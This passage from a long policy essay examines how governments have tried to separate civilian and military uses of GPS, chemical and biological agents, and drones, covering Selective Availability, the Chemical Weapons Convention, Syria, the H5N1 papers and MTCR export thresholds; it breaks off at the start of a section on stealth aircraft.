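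Because the clocks wandered, stations also had to send corrections often. The National Research Council calculated that without the degradation, one correction every 22 minutes would keep the error from a satellite's clock within 20 centimetres. With the degradation, corrections took up most of the capacity of the Coast Guard's radio channel, leaving little room for other safety messages.

The Coast Guard had worked on differential GPS since the 1980s, and in 1987 its researchers demonstrated an accuracy of 10 metres. On 15 August 1990, less than five months after Selective Availability began degrading the civilian signal, it started the first continuous public broadcast of corrections in the United States from Montauk Point, New York, according to MarineLink.

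The U.S. Coast Guard (1999) declared its national service operational in January 1996 and complete in March 1999. The service was unreliable at first, and Ocean Navigator complained of poor availability more than a year after the launch. But the Coast Guard expected more accurate navigation to halve the groundings and collisions caused by navigation errors. The US government was therefore paying the Air Force to degrade the signal and the Coast Guard to correct it. A fishing boat near an American harbour could find its position more accurately than the military's specification required.

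### The reviews of 1995

Congress ordered an independent study of the system's future, which the National Research Council carried out with the National Academy of Public Administration. The reviewers were hardly hostile to the Pentagon. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, chaired the academy's panel, and John Foster, a former Pentagon research chief, sat on the council's committee.

The Pentagon argued that an enemy would probably use the basic civilian signal, because differential GPS takes more effort and skill. If an enemy did set up a correction station, American forces could jam or destroy it. The National Research Council replied that anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could also manage differential GPS. A correction station was cheap, took less than an hour to install and could transmit in short, weak bursts that were hard to detect. Commercial services already offered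 accuracy close to one metre in most populated parts of the world. Russia's navigation system, GLONASS, was nearly complete and did not degrade its civilian signal.

The committee also questioned whether 100 metres was a useful limit. A missile that lands within 100 metres of its aim point can still spread chemical weapons over a city, whereas car navigation needs an accuracy of 5 to 20 metres. Greater accuracy would help an enemy hit a bridge or a command post. But many useful applications needed a better signal than some of the most harmful ones, so no single level of accuracy could have separated the two.

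The National Research Council called continued reliance on degrading the civilian signal "a strategy that ultimately will fail". The council and the National Academy of Public Administration both recommended setting the degradation to zero at once, keeping the option of restoring it for three years, and then removing it. In the two groups' joint summary, *The Global Positioning System* (1995), their chairmen wrote that the Pentagon had used the degradation as a "crutch" and should learn to deny navigation signals to an enemy in wartime.

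RAND's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study for the White House by a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, disagreed about the timing. It recommended keeping the degradation until the military had tested ways to block enemy use of GPS and the government had consulted its allies. This precaution was reasonable because both reviews agreed that American forces were not yet ready to fight while jamming GPS. But RAND also found that the degradation would be of limited use in the long run. It judged the existing threat from hostile use of GPS to be minor, partly because few countries outside the American alliances had the training and equipment to exploit the system.

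The reviews are better evidence of what an enemy could do than of what any enemy had done. RAND noted that there was no widely acknowledged evidence of hostile weapons guided by differential GPS, but warned that a country with access to a correction network might produce such a weapon within 12 to 18 months.

### From global degradation to local jamming

In March 1996 President Clinton committed the United States to ending the degradation of the civilian signal within ten years. He ended it early, and errors shrank a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports that one test receiver had a circular error of 2.8 metres in the first hours.

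Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said a better signal would help transport, science and business, and would let emergency crews tell which side of a motorway to go to. He added that threat assessments had found that ending the degradation would have minimal impact on national security, and that the military had shown it could block GPS in a particular region when it needed to. The defence secretary had recommended the decision, so the department that had defended the policy five years earlier had changed its position.

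Selective Availability lasted ten years and five weeks. This matches von Neumann's ten-year figure, but the match is misleading because outsiders could get around the policy well before it ended. Anyone with the right equipment could do so near Montauk Point within five months, and in most populated areas by 1995. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced that the next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal.

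Other countries built rival systems even after the policy ended, although its critics had hoped that ending it might discourage them. The European Union's Galileo began offering services in 2016, and China completed the global version of BeiDou in 2020. This was probably because foreign users worried mainly about American military control of GPS rather than its accuracy, as RAND had noted in 1995. A typical smartphone now uses GPS, GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou together, so degrading the American signal alone would achieve very little.

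Armed forces now rely on jamming, which overwhelms the weak satellite signals with radio noise, and spoofing, which transmits false signals that receivers treat as real. Both work against every satellite constellation and against differential GPS. In principle, they can also be confined to a war zone, so a farmer in Brazil need not lose accuracy because of a war in Europe.

The interference spreads well beyond the fighting. Russia and Ukraine both jam satellite navigation on a large scale to stop each other's missiles and drones. In 2024 the Finnish airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month because of GPS interference. Israel's army acknowledged in April 2024 that it was disrupting navigation signals, and phones in Tel Aviv showed locations in Beirut. Civilians near a conflict can therefore be worse off than they were under Selective Availability, which still gave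 them a position reliable to within about 100 metres.

### The encrypted signal and the limits on receivers

The United States still keeps a separate signal for its forces and selected allies. Since 31 January 1994 it has encrypted the military code almost continuously, so only receivers with the right key can use it. The signal's main benefits are that an enemy cannot easily forge it and that American forces can jam the civilian frequency while navigating on another, though it no longer gives them a monopoly on accuracy.

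In 1995 that second benefit was largely theoretical. The civilian code has only 1,023 digits and the military code about 6 trillion, so a military receiver usually found the civilian code first and used it to find its place in the longer one. If American forces jammed the civilian signal, their own receivers would have trouble starting up. The National Research Council therefore wanted receivers that could find the military code directly. Since 2005 the United States has launched satellites with a newer military signal, M-code, that receivers can find without using the civilian one. Equipping the forces to use it has taken much longer than the council expected.

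Encryption does not prevent jamming. RAND estimated that a battery-powered one-watt jammer about four kilometres away could make an ordinary military receiver of the time lose the signal. Better antennas and motion sensors help. But in 2024 Ukrainian forces reported that Russian jamming was causing many American guided shells to miss, even though the shells used the encrypted signal.

Export controls on fast receivers have also survived. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 governments to restrict exports of missile technology, covers airborne receivers that work at more than 600 metres per second, as well as any receiver designed for a large missile. Many ordinary receivers also stop giving positions above about 515 metres per second or 18 kilometres, limits that date from older export rules. An airliner flies at about 250 metres per second, so almost no civilian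 notices. (People who launch high-altitude balloons do, because some receivers switch off when they pass the height limit, however slowly they are rising.)

These limits are meant to keep cheap, ready-made guidance out of ballistic missiles. A Scud with a range of 300 kilometres reaches roughly 1,500 metres per second, far above the speed limit on an ordinary receiver. The limits do not stop slower weapons, including drones that use satellite navigation and most cruise missiles. RAND considered cruise missiles the most serious future threat from hostile use of GPS.

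It is hard to tell how much the limits hinder even ballistic missiles. The limits are usually a few lines of software, the civilian signal's format is public, and a government that can build a ballistic missile can probably build a receiver too. RAND calculated that GPS would make missiles such as the Scud only 20 to 25 per cent more accurate, too little to matter much, because most of their error comes from other sources. The limits may have lasted partly because they inconvenience civilians so little and the most capable buyers can make unrestricted receivers themselves.

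The encrypted signal is a more convincing success. Many governments would like to read or forge it, but nobody is publicly known to have broken the encryption in almost 33 years. A government that had done so would keep quiet, however. Civilians have little reason to try, because the free signal now meets most of their needs. A captured key also becomes useless once the military changes it.

Selective Availability had neither advantage. Every civilian receiver in an area picked up nearly the same error, so anyone at a known point could measure the error and share it with the others. Sailors, surveyors and pilots wanted it removed for legitimate reasons, and companies and civilian agencies built networks to correct it. An enemy could use these networks too, just by buying a compatible receiver.

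## Chemical and biological weapons: bans defined by purpose

Chlorine can't be made safe for civilian sale the way the US Air Force could degrade the civilian GPS signal, because any grade of it can poison people. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and chemical companies use it to make plastics. On 22 April 1915, German troops released it from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. A century later, the Syrian air force dropped it on rebel-held areas. Governments that wanted to ban chemical weapons but keep the chemical industry therefore had to define the ban by what people do with a chemical.

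### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a purpose the treaty permits. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, prohibits purposes rather than chemicals, so it also covers substances that nobody has invented yet, according to the disarmament website The Trench.

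Intent is hard to prove, and anyone caught with a toxic chemical can claim a peaceful purpose. The definition therefore also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, describes this as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element. A waterworks with a month's supply of chlorine passes both parts of the test, but an air force squadron with no water to treat would have difficulty justifying a hundred cylinders. Shells and other devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals count as weapons in their own right.

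The Non-Proliferation Treaty also permits or forbids activities according to their purpose, but so few plants handle uranium that nuclear inspectors can account for it by the kilogram. The world makes tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year, too much for any inspectorate to track.

### Lists, declarations and inspections

Intent is too indefinite for inspectors to work with, so the treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) sets out the criteria for each schedule, which combine how dangerous a chemical is with how widely it is used for legitimate purposes.

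| Schedule | Legitimate use | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent | A member may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total |
| 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Certain ingredients of nerve agents | Plants above a set size declare their output and accept inspection |
| 3 | May be large-scale and commercial | Phosgene, a war gas that is also an industrial raw material | As for Schedule 2, with lighter inspection |

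Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because members could not realistically declare every user. The schedules determine only what members must declare and what inspectors may routinely check, so an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone holds it to hurt people.

A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague, then verifies that the weapons are destroyed and visits ordinary chemical plants. Several thousand plants are open to inspection. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November 2026, welcomed a budget for 241 industry inspections in 2027, so inspectors will not visit most plants that year.

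The treaty has a stronger procedure for undeclared sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to stop it within twelve hours. On paper, this solves the problem nuclear inspectors had with hidden plants in Iraq, but no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. A government that demanded one might have to reveal its intelligence, be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or face a demand in return.

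### What members destroyed

The treaty has 193 members; Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not among them. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The OPCW (2023) confirmed the destruction of the last of these stockpiles on 7 July 2023. According to NACWC, the final weapon destroyed was a sarin-filled rocket at Blue Grass in Kentucky.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000. Together they had owned almost all of the declared total. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017. The United States had agreed to finish in 2007 but needed several extensions, mainly because burning or neutralising old munitions near American towns was slow, expensive and unpopular.

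The total covers only what governments chose to declare. The Malaysian Insight's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) listed Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria as members suspected of hiding stocks. Inspectors have since found some of Syria's hidden stocks.

### Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The attack, on 21 August, killed more than 1,400 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. President Bashar al-Assad's government gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken the last of its declared stock out of the country by June 2014.

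Syria had not declared everything, and inspectors said so from early on. OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias reported in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that Syria had resolved only 7 of 26 outstanding issues with its declaration. The government had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

The attacks also continued. In 2018, OPCW members set up a team to identify the perpetrators. It has issued five reports, attributing attacks to the Syrian armed forces in four and to the Islamic State group in one (OPCW, 2026). In the latest, from January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. The Syrian Observer's *Syria Advances in Eradicating the Chemical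 Weapons Legacy and Deepening International Cooperation* identifies the gas as chlorine.

The team has attributed six attacks to Syrian forces, four of them with chlorine. Assad's government could legally own chlorine after 2013, so inspectors would have had no grounds to take it away. Banning chlorine only as a weapon made the attacks illegal but no harder to carry out, which is the main weakness of defining a ban by purpose.

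Exposure also brought little punishment. In 2017 Russia used its UN Security Council veto to end an earlier joint UN-OPCW investigation. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member, but it had no visible effect on Assad.

Inspectors made faster progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they announced that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July Syria regained its vote in the OPCW, according to WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). It was the first verified destruction of chemical weapons in Syria since 2014.

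Even a cooperative government can lose track of items that inspectors need to examine. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders and learned that they had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. Syria's UN ambassador said the cylinders had been empty and blamed a lapse in coordination.

### Poisons that were on no list

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the same poison. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent of the same family. Britain holds Russia responsible for both poisonings, but Russia denies responsibility.

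OPCW laboratories confirmed the poison in each case. Novichok agents were not on any schedule at the time of the Salisbury attack, and members did not add them to Schedule 1 until 2019. The new entries did not cover the variant used on Navalny. Making either agent to kill was still illegal under the general purpose criterion. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, a chemist could have stayed within the law by altering a molecule.

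The same reasoning applied in February 2026, when Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and researchers once studied it as a possible painkiller. Arias replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. His reply settled how the law classifies the substance but did not identify who had used it.

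### Tear gas in Ukraine

Tear gas is an even clearer example of a ban defined by purpose. Police may use it on rioters, but a soldier who throws the same canister into an enemy trench breaks the treaty. One reason for the rule is that troops who are gassed cannot tell which gas it is and may respond with something worse. Another is that tear gas can help soldiers kill people. Reuters reported in July 2025 that, according to Western intelligence, Russian forces were using it to drive Ukrainian soldiers into the open and then shooting at them (cited in The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*).

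The evidence has grown stronger since May 2024, when the OPCW called the accusations from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", according to the Kyiv Independent. That November, the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories working separately had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. Two more reports in 2025 confirmed CS in samples from other places along the front.

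None of these reports named the user. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the inspectorate as explaining that its mandate never included establishing where the grenades came from. The inspectorate has the power to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and members would have to vote to extend that power.

Ukraine therefore conducted its own investigation with OPCW help. The report, published on 17 November 2026, concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a tear-gas grenade on Ukrainian troops in September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) notes that this was the first time an investigation had linked the gas to the Russian military. Ukraine says there have been 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left troops needing medical care.

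The OPCW has said that Ukraine's handling of evidence meets its standards. Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report relies on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons and, in TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*, complained that inspectors had tested samples collected only by Ukrainians. The complaint is partly fair, since a party to the war supplied the evidence. But Russia has not shown that anyone tampered with it, and the laboratory results leave little doubt that someone has been using tear gas on the battlefield.

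On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible. So far, the purpose test has been enough to establish a violation, but officially naming a culprit requires a political decision.

### The biological treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is older than the chemical treaty and has nearly as many members. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under a similar test, members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. Vaccine makers and hospital laboratories can therefore still grow dangerous microbes.

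The limit on quantity is less useful in biology than in chemistry because a small, legal collection of microbes can grow into a large, illegal stock. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectorate. A small office in Geneva helps members exchange voluntary reports, and a government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose companies' trade secrets and would not catch cheats, because a weapons laboratory can look just like a civilian one. Supporters answered that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier.

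The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official keepers, and it broke the treaty from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for making drugs and vaccines, as cover for a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. The cover worked well because Biopreparat did make medicines.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the laboratory, but outside scientists could not establish the cause until they visited in the 1990s. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. Russia let American and British experts into some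 civilian institutes but never opened its main military laboratories to them.

Roughly sixteen years passed between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection, three times as long as von Neumann thought a military secret could last. Strong suspicion began much sooner, but suspicion alone gave other governments little to act on. The general purpose criterion is of little help when nobody may inspect an institute's work. In Iran, other governments could act on inspectors' measurements.

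### Dividing a scientific paper in two

Both treaties leave knowledge alone. In 2011 the American government tried to draw a line through knowledge itself.

Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had studied whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic. H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Each group had produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health had paid for the work, and the groups sent their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

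In December 2011 a board that advises the government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Health officials and scientists with a good reason would receive the full text privately. (Some AI developers now attempt a comparable division when they filter biological data out of what their models learn from.)

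Supporters of the plan had a serious argument, since a virus that spread easily and killed even a small fraction of the people it infected could cause more deaths than any chemical weapon. Opponents replied that laboratories monitoring bird flu needed the findings to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Others doubted that the monitoring was fast or thorough enough to use the findings.

The practical difficulties mattered at least as much. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers could be trusted, including those in the countries where the virus was circulating, and then stop them from passing the text on. Export rules and freedom-of-information law complicated this further. Fouchier had also presented his results at a conference in September, and reviewers and colleagues had already seen the manuscripts. In February 2012 a meeting of mostly flu specialists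 at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

In March the American board reviewed revised versions, which made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had been less deadly to ferrets than many had feared. The board now backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript abroad, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six months after the board had asked for cuts.

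This outcome fits von Neumann's claim. But the board reviewed the papers only after the government had funded the research and the results had begun to circulate. IBM kept its method of breaking ciphers secret for about sixteen years by deciding early on not to publish it. The H5N1 case is strong evidence against trying to publish only part of a finished paper, but much weaker evidence against controlling the research that leads to it.

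American policy has since moved in that direction. From March 2012, agencies had to review proposals for certain risky experiments with listed agents. In 2014 the government stopped funding work that might make influenza and two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended such research at home until the White House science office had written new rules. The office missed its 120-day deadline in September 2025.

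"Gain of function" means giving an organism a new or stronger ability. Biologists routinely do this for harmless reasons, so the effect of any restriction depends mostly on how officials define "dangerous". Too broad a definition stops work on vaccines, and too narrow a one misses experiments that nobody thought to list. The chemical treaty avoids this problem because it has a general ban based on purpose and uses lists only to direct inspectors. A funding agency cannot easily do the same. The H5N1 researchers had a peaceful purpose, and testing their intentions would not address their critics' worries about accidents and what other people might do with the results.

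### Did the test work, or were the weapons not worth keeping?

Sceptics can explain much of this record without the purpose test. Gas blows back on the wind, slows down the army that uses it and does limited harm to troops with masks. The main powers in Europe stockpiled it in the Second World War but did not use it against each other's armies. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, when the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American chemical stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the chemical treaty took effect. Of that treaty's 193 members, 185 declared no stockpile, so most gave up very little by joining.

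The violations also fit this explanation. Some governments apparently used toxic chemicals where they still worked better than other weapons. Syria used chlorine against people without masks, tear gas is useful against men in trenches, and a rare poison suits an assassin who hopes to escape detection.

But some governments have valued these weapons, which weakens the sceptics' argument. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads. Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, and its generals evidently found it effective. The ban itself also reduces the weapons' value. An army that expects sanctions or air strikes if it uses gas has less reason to buy gas shells and train soldiers to fire them. Assad surrendered 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents because of such a threat.

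It is likely that governments accepted the bans because the weapons had little military value, and that the purpose test made the bans workable. Without the test, governments would have had to choose between banning chlorine and permitting gas warfare. Von Neumann argued that whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage over those who keep it. For these weapons, the advantage was small enough that most governments were willing to forgo it. Chemical weapons are a real but limited counterexample to his claim that useful and harmful technology can never be separated, because the chemical industry has flourished for almost thirty years while the declared arsenals have disappeared.

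The purpose test has worked best against large stockpiles. No government could explain 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons as medical research, and hiding them would take many people and buildings. A poisoner needs only a small amount, which a laboratory could plausibly hold for legitimate work, and the authorities may not learn its purpose until someone has used it.

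## Armed drones and stealth aircraft

In 1987 the United States and six other governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which restricts exports of missiles and drones based on how far they can fly and how much they can carry, regardless of the buyer's purpose. It also limits exports of satellite navigation receivers that work at high speeds. Armed drones have still spread widely. Stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them hard for radar to detect, have spread far more slowly. Only the United States, Russia and China have put stealth fighters of their own design into service.

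The two technologies test von Neumann's claims in different ways. Drones have many civilian uses, so controls that held back only the military ones would be evidence against him. Stealth has almost no civilian use to separate from the military one, so it shows only how long a military lead can last.

### The 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram line

The regime's founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. A simple nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kilograms, and a missile needs a range of roughly 300 kilometres to strike a neighbouring enemy. MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* set "a strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I systems, which can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Governments may approve such exports on rare occasions, but may not export factories to make these systems. They have more freedom to export Category II systems,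 which include drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload. The regime is voluntary, and each government decides for itself what to sell.

Smaller drones fall outside both categories, according to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. The table applies the thresholds to some well-known drones, using approximate published figures.

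| Drone | Maker | Payload | Range | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | United States | 1,700 kg | 1,900 km | I |
| Wing Loong II | China | 480 kg | well over 300 km | II, as advertised |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Turkey | 150 kg | well over 300 km | II |
| Shahed-136 | Iran | 50 kg | well over 1,000 km | II |
| Small camera quadcopter | Mostly China | under 1 kg | under 30 km | None |

The Wing Loong II's advertised payload is 20 kilograms below the limit, but the drone may still fall into Category I because the regime counts what an aircraft could carry with less fuel. A drone with fuel for several thousand kilometres could leave 100 kilograms of it behind, carry 580 kilograms of explosives and still fly 300 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites press and expert reports that identify China as an exporter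 of Category I drones, possibly because of this rule. China is not a member of the regime, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

### Who filled the gap

The United States first fired a missile from a Predator drone in 2001, and for the next decade it shared armed drones with almost no other country. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that another 18 countries acquired them from 2011 to 2019. It also reports that 11 of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to just one country in the same period.

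By March 2025, 48 states were operating larger, reusable armed drones, and 23 of them had got their first from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). This count and the earlier ones may use slightly different definitions. Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but the TB2's small payload keeps it out of Category I, so Turkey could sell it widely without breaking the guidelines.

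The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the American defence research institute CNAS, lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of the sales, China 26 per cent and the United States only 8 per cent. CNAS blames American adherence to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) for creating an opportunity for Turkey and China.

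That is probably only part of the explanation. The United States relaxed its interpretation of the rules in July 2020 but still rarely exported armed drones in the following years. A Reaper costs several times as much as a TB2, and Turkey delivers quickly. Under its 2015 export policy, the United States also made buyers agree to principles of proper use (CNAS 2017). Even without the MTCR, some governments that bought Turkish or Chinese drones would have found the American ones too expensive or too closely supervised.

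### Drones below the line in Ukraine

The MTCR does not cover small quadcopters because their range is too short. Both armies in Ukraine use camera drones to find targets and drop grenades. They also use first-person-view drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target. These developed from racing drones, cost a few hundred dollars each and typically carry a kilogram or two of explosive for 10 to 20 kilometres. Their motors, cameras and radios come largely from the hobby market, whose suppliers are mostly in China.

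Ukrainian officials said their country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. President Putin said Russia made about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, and the totals mix tiny drones with large ones. Even at half these figures, the armies would be using these drones more like ammunition than aircraft.

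The Shahed-136 is a slow, propeller-driven drone that crashes into a target up to 2,000 kilometres away. Russia, a member of the MTCR, bought it from Iran in 2022 and then set up its own production in Tatarstan. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated the output at about 2,700 a month. Together, a month's drones could carry 135 tonnes of explosive, but each carries only 50 kilograms, far below the 500-kilogram payload threshold for Category I.

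The thresholds failed here because they measure what a single vehicle can do. That makes sense for nuclear weapons, since one warhead can destroy a city. Conventional drones do their damage through accuracy and numbers, which the regime does not take into account. RAND studies cited by the Congressional Research Service had played down the danger that buyers would convert reconnaissance drones into cruise missiles. Iran instead designed a cheap drone to serve as a missile from the start. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes such drones as increasingly similar to short-range missiles and existing controls as covering only parts of the threat.

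A lower threshold would not have solved the problem for quadcopters. Farmers, surveyors and film-makers buy them in large numbers, and the cheapest sellers are outside Western control. The Chinese manufacturer DJI stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, and China began restricting exports of some drones and parts the following year, but both armies kept getting them through intermediaries. Because a quadcopter can be built from a few motors, a camera and a circuit board, a government would have to control those components, which are also used in toys.

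### How the United States moved the line

American officials had wanted to change the MTCR since 2017, but all 35 members have to agree to an amendment, and the officials could not persuade the others. In 2020 the first Trump administration changed its own practice instead and began treating Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, set out the government's reasoning in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. The speed limit separated the Reaper, which flies at less than 500 kilometres an hour, from most cruise missiles. This distinction has since proved less reliable than it looked, because the Shahed is used like a cruise missile but flies at about 180 kilometres an hour.

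On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for piloted fighters. The MTCR exempts piloted aircraft, so this largely removes the presumption of denial. Kuramitsu's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (2025) quotes an American official as saying the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

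The old rule was inconsistent, because the regime never covered the F-16, which can carry a nuclear bomb and several times the Reaper's payload. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later help justify one for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Any member that wants to export such missiles can now point out that the United States reinterpreted the rules alone when it wanted to sell drones.

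Civilian drones fall under separate rules, which the Commerce Department has loosened twice in 2026. In *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), its Bureau of Industry and Security concedes that consumers can now cheaply buy capabilities that once gave armies an advantage. From January, exporters no longer needed a licence to send drones that fly for less than an hour to most countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In August the bureau raised the flight time at which national-security controls begin, from 30 minutes to three hours. Stricter controls still apply to any drone that can fly 300 kilometres, and to short-range drones with certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation equipment. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* explains that officials did not want adversaries buying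 cheap drones just to remove the sensors.

These changes help American firms sell drones abroad, but the United States still depends on imports. Cheap dual-use drones dominate the commercial market, and Chinese companies make many of them (Miller, Bresnick and colleagues, *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, 2025). On 5 August 2026 China imposed strict case-by-case review on exports of listed drones, key components and related technology to the United States (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026). It has since also revised its general drone controls, which have their own three-hour endurance threshold (Chen, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, 2026). The United States is now among the countries that a supplier of small drones is trying to exclude, whereas the MTCR's founders assumed forty years ago that the West had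 the technology and others wanted it.

### Stealth: a secret that was in a Soviet library

A radar detects an aircraft by its echo. Designers weaken the echo by shaping the aircraft to reflect radio waves away from the radar, and by covering it with materials that absorb them.

A radar's signal spreads out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. To cut a radar's detection range to a tenth, an aircraft must reflect only one ten-thousandth as much. A radar that can detect an ordinary fighter at 300 kilometres would then detect the stealthy one at 30. If a small fault, such as a badly fitted panel, makes the stealthy aircraft reflect sixteen times as much, the range doubles to 60 kilometres. Ben Rich, who ran the secret Lockheed division that built the first stealth aircraft, recalled a test in which three screws that stood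 slightly above the surface ruined the result.

| Aircraft | Country | First flight | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
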